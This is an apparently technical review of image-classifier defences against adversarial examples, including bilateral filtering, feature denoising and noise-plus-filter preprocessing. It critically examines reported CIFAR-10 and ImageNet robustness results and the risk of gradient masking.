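Ratzlaff and Li used this method to train BFNet, their network with a bilateral filter as its first layer, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They thought adversarial training on ImageNet would take too much computation. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels.

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
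|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFNet, large | PGD | 87.1 | 55.2 | 50.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, no filter | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.6 |
| BFNet, small | PGD | 73.1 | 64.5 | 38.1 |
| BFNet, small | FGSM | 76.5 | 70.6 | 12.2 |

The large BFNet was 4.8 points more accurate than the network of Mądry and colleagues under PGD and 0.9 points less accurate under FGSM, with almost the same clean accuracy. Ratzlaff and Li appear to have taken the comparison figures from the earlier paper rather than training a network without the filter, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The last row shows that a filter does not make up for training on a weak attack.

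On MNIST, the filter did not improve accuracy under the worst attack on each network. BFNet's accuracy fell to 93.2% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the same as the lowest figure for Mądry and colleagues' network, which was under PGD. BFNet scored 98.0% under PGD, but FGSM lowered its accuracy to 95.5%. A one-step attack was therefore more effective than an iterative one, which is a sign of gradient masking.

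AutoAttack did not exist in 2018, and no AutoAttack result for BFNet seems to be available. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences by accuracy under AutoAttack, lists Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04%, about 1.6 points below the PGD figure in the table. BFNet's 50.4% would probably fall too, by an unknown amount. Ratzlaff and Li thought the filter had helped less on CIFAR-10 because the images are small and their edges indistinct, and they expected larger gains on ImageNet.

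### Filters inside the network

A small perturbation to an image's pixels can grow as it passes through a network. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared the feature maps of clean and adversarial images. Feature maps are the grids of numbers that a network's inner layers compute from an image. The maps of clean images were active mainly at the relevant objects, while those of adversarial images were also active across irrelevant background. The researchers therefore filtered the feature maps instead of the pixels.

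"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" adds four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152. Each block filters its input, applies a 1-by-1 convolution (which mixes channels but not positions), and adds the result to the unfiltered input. This lets the network learn how much of the filtered version to use. Removing the convolution reduced accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 45.5% to 36.8%, and removing the path for the unfiltered input caused training to fail.

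One of the filters tested was a bilateral filter with a 3-by-3 window. Unlike the bilateral filter that cleans pixels, it has no spatial factor or range width. It weights each neighbour by the dot product of its feature vector and the centre's, either used directly or computed after learned transformations and then exponentiated. Non-local means used the same weighting but averaged over the whole feature map.

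Xie and colleagues trained all the networks adversarially, using 30 steps of PGD with a limit of 16 grey levels. Against informed attackers, the bilateral blocks did better than both the plain network and "null" blocks, which kept the convolution but had no filter, so extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. The paper shows this comparison only as a graph. Non-local means did best, raising accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing just any error.

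The bilateral filter's advantage disappeared in a test with 2017 contest attacks, whose makers did not know the network. The attacks changed images by up to 32 grey levels, and an image counted as correct only if the network labelled all five attacked versions correctly. The plain network scored 43.1%, and the network with null blocks, which contain no filter, scored 44.1%. Mean, median and bilateral blocks scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, while non-local means reached 46.4%. The local filters, including the bilateral one, therefore gave no convincing benefit over null blocks.

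### Noise followed by filtering

Stalder and colleagues use a preprocessor that adds independent Gaussian noise to every colour value and then applies the bilateral filter repeatedly. It runs during both training and use, drawing new noise each time. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a standard deviation of about 46 grey levels, far more than the 8 levels by which an attacker may change each value.

Their argument for the combination concerns the shape of the region that an attacker can use. For an image x, this region contains every point within the attacker's budget r that the network labels wrongly but a person would still see as the original class. They hold the region's volume, V, fixed and ask which shape would be worst for each defence.

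Against an idealised filter that halves every perturbation, the attacker needs wrongly labelled points within r/2 of the original. The cheapest way to provide them, in terms of volume, is a thin filament that runs inwards from the edge. The filament cannot be infinitely thin, because the theory assumes that the decision boundary bends only to a limited degree. If S is the smallest possible cross-section and λ_min is the smallest factor by which the filter shrinks any direction, a successful attack is possible once

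V ≥ r · (1 − λ_min) · S

Noise has the opposite weakness. It moves the attacked image in a random direction, which almost certainly takes it out of a thin filament but is much less likely to take it out of a large ball. A region can defeat both defences only if it has a filament that reaches close to the original and a ball at the filament's end, and the filament leaves less volume for the ball. Stalder and colleagues conclude that noise and filtering are complementary.

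### Where the theory is idealised

This argument assumes the same idealised filter as the Jacobian argument. A real bilateral filter lets some perturbations through at full strength, so an attack can succeed if there is a wrongly labelled region at the outer edge of the perturbation budget, even without a filament.

The treatment of noise raises a larger problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image by an L2 distance of about 9.9. An attack that changes every value by 8 grey levels moves it by only about 1.7. Stalder and colleagues bound the chance that an attack survives the noise by

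1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)

where ρ is the radius of a ball with volume V, σ is the typical length of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Since the region lies within the budget, ρ is at most 1.7, and the formula limits the attacker's success to about 14%. In their own experiment with noise alone, an attack that averaged over the noise cut accuracy from 68.5% to 12.0%.

The discrepancy arises because the theory counts only wrongly labelled points within the budget, while noise carries the image far outside it, and real regions with a wrong label can extend much further than the budget. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, only the noise perpendicular to it matters, and this has a typical length of 0.18, compared with 9.9 for the noise as a whole. An attack that goes 0.1 past a flat boundary survives the noise 71% of the time, and one that goes 0.5 past it survives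 99.7% of the time. Noise is therefore good at undoing minimal-change attacks but much less effective against attacks that use the whole budget.

The formula also describes noise in one dimension. In 3,072 dimensions, the length of the noise hardly varies, so a ball with a radius 10% larger than that length would contain almost every noisy image. The formula would put the chance of a noisy image falling inside the ball at 73%, which is too low for an upper bound.

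Finally, the argument compares defences on a fixed region V, but the experiments train a new network for each defence. Training with noise changes the decision boundary, and the theory does not predict by how much, so it gives a reason to test the combination but does not guarantee that it works.

### The CIFAR-10 ablation

Stalder and colleagues tested the parts separately and together on EfficientNet-B0, without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels. The filter ran 10 times except in the fifth row, where they raised the number to 50 after training. EoT-PGD averages its gradients over the noise. Fast adversarial training uses one-step attacks to reduce computation.

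| Defence | Clean | FGSM | APGD, 10 steps | EoT-PGD, 50 steps | APGD, L2 | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Noise | 68.5 | 22.8 | 25.5 | 12.0 | 49.6 | 43.0 |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9 | 33.9 | 36.5 | 18.9 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5 | 30.8 | 28.1 | 15.1 | 54.1 | 41.8 |
| Noise, then 50 passes | 67.4 | 43.9 | 47.3 | 30.8 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
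| Fast adversarial training | 71.0 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 40.3 | 58.6 | 20.9 |

Under APGD, noise alone raised accuracy from 0.2% to 25.5%, the filter alone raised it to 1.0%, and the two together raised it to 36.5%. The combined gain of 36.3 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains, which is 26.1 points. Stalder and colleagues call this effect supralinear and found it for every attack in the table except L2 APGD.

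Complementary regions are one explanation, but a simple threshold could produce the same pattern. Suppose an unprotected network resists changes of up to 1 grey level on some image, a filter doubles this limit, and noise raises it to 5 levels. Neither the filter nor the noise alone withstands an attack of 8 levels, but together they withstand 10. The filter doubles the limit with or without noise, but this changes the outcome of the attack only when noise has already brought the limit close to 8. Measuring each network's accuracy at several values of epsilon could help separate the two explanations.

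The accuracy of noise followed by filtering depended on the attack, dropping from 36.5% under APGD to 18.9% under EoT-PGD. The filter's benefit over noise alone also shrank, from 11.0 percentage points to 6.9. EoT-PGD used only two noise draws at each step, so more draws might lower these figures further.

APGD was also weaker than it should have been. Single-step FGSM lowered accuracy more than ten steps of APGD did on four of the six networks in the table. Randomness cannot be the only reason, because the same happened with fast adversarial training, which adds no noise at test time. With that training, 50 steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 40.3%, compared with 48.1% under APGD. The 36.5% figure therefore overstates accuracy under a competent attack, even apart from the effect of the noise.

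Fast adversarial training looks better than the preprocessor under EoT-PGD, by 9.5 points against the 50-pass version, and also keeps more clean accuracy. The preprocessor did much better against Carlini-Wagner, but that attack used a margin of zero, so its images lie just past the decision boundary, where fresh noise can easily move them back. An attacker who knew about the noise would choose a larger margin.

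### The effect of order

Adding noise before the filter should help accuracy on clean images, because the filter smooths away part of the noise. If the noise is added after the filter, it reaches the classifier at full strength, which hurts clean accuracy but also displaces the attacked image more. Stalder and colleagues conclude that theory cannot determine which order resists attacks better.

Their derivation appears to contain a sign error. It scales the attacker's region by the inverse of the filter Jacobian's determinant and assumes this inverse is below 1 for a filter that shrinks perturbations. But if the filter halves two independent directions, the determinant is 1/4 and its inverse is 4. The conclusion that full-strength noise displaces an attack more is still correct, because a filter applied after the noise shrinks the noise as well.

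On CIFAR-10, adding the noise first gave higher accuracy in every column, by 8.4 points under APGD and 3.8 under EoT-PGD. Clean accuracy differed by 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs, so higher clean accuracy does not explain the advantage under attack. On Imagenet10, the order made little difference.

### Imagenet10

On the ten-class ImageNet subset, combining the filter with noise gave almost no improvement over noise alone. The attacks were limited to changes of 4 grey levels. The noise was stronger than on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of about 81 grey levels, assuming pixel values were scaled from 0 to 1.

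| Defence | Clean | FGSM | APGD | EoT-PGD | TABPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Noise | 87.4 | 45.3 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Noise, then filter | 86.6 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 39.0 |
| Filter, then noise | 85.5 | 44.8 | 39.8 | 39.1 | 40.4 |

Most of the results under attack varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so the differences between the last three rows are not convincing. Noise alone also kept clean accuracy within 0.5 points of the undefended network, and it would be the simpler choice on this dataset.

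Stalder and colleagues suggest saturation, meaning that combining noise and filtering gains little if each already stops most of the attacks that either can stop. This is possible, since the filter alone reached 27.0% here under APGD, far more than on CIFAR-10. But the two experiments also used different noise, filter widths and attack limits, so the dataset may not be the cause. Running the CIFAR-10 network with stronger noise would test the idea more directly.

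### Adversarially trained networks

The highest scores come from combining the preprocessor with adversarial training. Stalder and colleagues used WideResNets, which are named for their depth and width. A WRN-28-10, for example, has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in a basic version. They trained the networks with TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image. They also used extra training images generated by a diffusion model.

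The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. "Passes" is the number of filter passes in training and in use. The last column shows accuracy against the version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise, which is unnecessary for networks without noise.

| Network | Epochs | Extra images | Passes | Clean | AutoAttack | Averaging AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
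| WRN-28-4 | 400 | 1 million | none | 87.44 | 58.28 | – |
| WRN-28-4 | 400 | 1 million | 10 / 50 | 86.32 | 67.24 | 62.36 |
| WRN-28-10 | 400 | 1 million | none | 88.96 | 61.60 | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 400 | 1 million | 10 / 50 | 87.70 | 68.56 | 63.68 |
| WRN-28-10 | 400 | 1 million | 20 / 80 | 88.24 | 69.60 | 67.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 20 million | none | 90.12 | 64.40 | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 20 million | 20 / 80 | 90.52 | 73.08 | 70.9 |
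| WRN-82-12, earlier work | 3,000 | 150 million | none | 93.04 | 71.41 | – |
| WRN-82-12 | 3,000 | 50 million | 20 / 100 | 90.12 | 74.32 | 73.00 |

The previous best network without later modifications, a WRN-94-16 from 2024, scores 73.71%. The largest network with the preprocessor scored 0.6 points higher under standard AutoAttack but 0.7 points lower under the averaging version. The averaging version gives the fairer comparison because standard AutoAttack does not correct for gradients that change with every draw of noise.

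Either difference could be due to chance. Stalder and colleagues probably tested on only 2,500 images, because all eight standard AutoAttack figures they measured themselves are multiples of 0.04%. The chance of that happening with the full 10,000 test images is about one in 65,000. With 2,500 images, a score of 74% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Each network was also trained only once.

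The evidence from the smaller networks is clearer because their controls come from the same laboratory. Under the averaging attack, the preprocessor gained 4.1 points on WRN-28-4, 2.1 and 5.6 on the briefly trained WRN-28-10, and 6.5 on the longer-trained one. Measured with standard AutoAttack, these gains were 7 to 9 points.

Even the 6.5-point gain depends on a weak control. RobustBench lists a WRN-28-10 that also used 20 million artificial images, with 67.31% accuracy under AutoAttack and 92.44% clean accuracy. Stalder and colleagues' own version without the preprocessor reached only 64.40% and 90.12%. They acknowledge a gap between published and reproduced results but could not explain it. Compared with the published network, the gain is only 3.6 points, and clean accuracy with the preprocessor is 1.9 points lower.

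None of these experiments isolates the effect of the bilateral filter. Because of the computation required, Stalder and colleagues trained the WideResNets only with noise followed by filtering, not with noise alone. On Imagenet10, noise alone did as well as the combination, so it might account for much of the WideResNets' gain too.

### Clean accuracy and training cost

Compared with its controls, the preprocessor changed clean accuracy only slightly, from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.4. The largest network, however, reached only 90.12% clean accuracy, compared with 93.04% for the earlier WRN-82-12 and 93.68% for the WRN-94-16. Stalder and colleagues attribute most of this drop to using a third as many artificial images and to small differences in training, but they did not train a control of that size.

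Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy more than the preprocessor does. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that their clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average.

The preprocessor's main practical advantage may be that it reduces the computation needed for training. Stalder and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Their WRN-82-12 took about 20 days to train on eight graphics processors. A hundred filter passes add less than 0.1% to the computation this network needs for one image.

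They fitted a line to accuracy under standard AutoAttack against the logarithm of training computation, once for earlier networks and once for their own. According to these fits, their method needs about 14% of the usual computation to reach 60% accuracy and 37% to reach 74%, so the saving shrinks as accuracy rises. If the largest network scored 73.00% instead of 74.32%, its computation would be about 52% of the usual amount rather than 38%, which would still be a substantial saving, provided the robustness is real.

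### The suspicion of gradient masking

Stalder and colleagues suspect that their defence partly masks gradients. The preprocessor's advantage grew when attacks exceeded the limit used in training, and it was also large for L2 attacks, which training had not included. Under their own attack, TABPDA, the advantage did not grow in the same way at larger limits. But since some advantage remained, they argue that a substantial part of the robustness is genuine.

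When TABPDA computes gradients, it leaves out the noise and only filters the image. Stalder and colleagues treat this noiseless output as the exact average of the preprocessor's random outputs, since the noise averages to zero. That would be correct for a linear filter, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the image, and strong noise changes them drastically. The average of many filtered noisy images can therefore differ from the filtered noiseless image. The classifier is also nonlinear, so even the correct average image would not give the average gradient.

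The attack also ran for only 10 steps, and on Imagenet10 it was weaker than APGD and EoT-PGD against every network. The advantage that remained under TABPDA is therefore weak evidence of how much of the robustness is genuine.

Masking would affect training as well as testing, because the attack used in adversarial training also computes gradients through the noise and the filter. If those gradients are poor, the network trains on weaker adversarial images than intended. Stalder and colleagues raise this problem themselves and propose using TABPDA during training.

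### AutoAttack and random defences

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show that AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of a denoiser combined with randomness. They put a small denoising network in front of a classifier, kept the classifier's weights fixed, and trained the denoiser on adversarial images for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. Every part was differentiable, yet gradient attacks mostly failed. Gradient-free attacks still partly worked, so the researchers built three such models and chose one at random for each prediction, which defeated those attacks too.

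On CIFAR-10, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, this system scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, but an attack designed for it reduced accuracy to 18.2%. Stalder and colleagues' defence may not fail as badly, because the bilateral filter is a fixed formula rather than a trained denoiser, and they train the classifier together with the preprocessor. Still, the example shows that a high AutoAttack score is not enough evidence for a defence of this kind.

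Boytsov and colleagues point out that the averaging version of AutoAttack contains only gradient attacks and omits Square Attack, the component that could get around masked gradients. The score of 73.00% therefore accounts for the noise, but it was obtained without thoroughly testing whether the filter masks gradients.

cleverhans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) argues that most random defences lack sufficient randomness, and notes that it is unclear why breaking them should require averaging at all. Poor gradients can also make a test of a random defence misleading. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) makes this criticism of BaRT, a defence that applies many image transformations in random order, because its original evaluation only approximated their gradients.

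Randomness also gives an attacker repeated chances. If adding noise restores an image's original label 80% of the time, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of fooling the classifier at least once. A test that classifies each attacked image only once does not measure this risk.

### The current ranking

Stalder and colleagues' network is not listed on RobustBench. According to Boytsov and colleagues, RobustBench does not accept randomised models. As of April 2026, the WRN-94-16 still led its CIFAR-10 ranking for perturbations of up to 8 grey levels, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 robust networks in this category, none newer than 2024.

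MeanSparse, which modifies the same WRN-94-16 after training, is in second place. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, and RobustBench ranks it by the lower figure. This explains why Stalder and colleagues claim to be second on AutoAttack, where their 74.32% is just below MeanSparse's 75.28%, and third overall, where their 73.00% is just below its 73.10%.

No other group appears to have re-evaluated the adversarially trained networks. One test that needs little compute would create adversarial images on a similar network without the preprocessor and then submit them to the defended one, which avoids gradients through the noise and the filter. Adding such a transfer attack lowered the accuracy of another network on RobustBench, a WideResNet with a differential equation solver inside it, from 71.28% to 64.20%. A more thorough test would compute exact gradients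 through all the filter passes, as Ye and colleagues did for 50 passes, and run several hundred attack steps with many noise draws in each.
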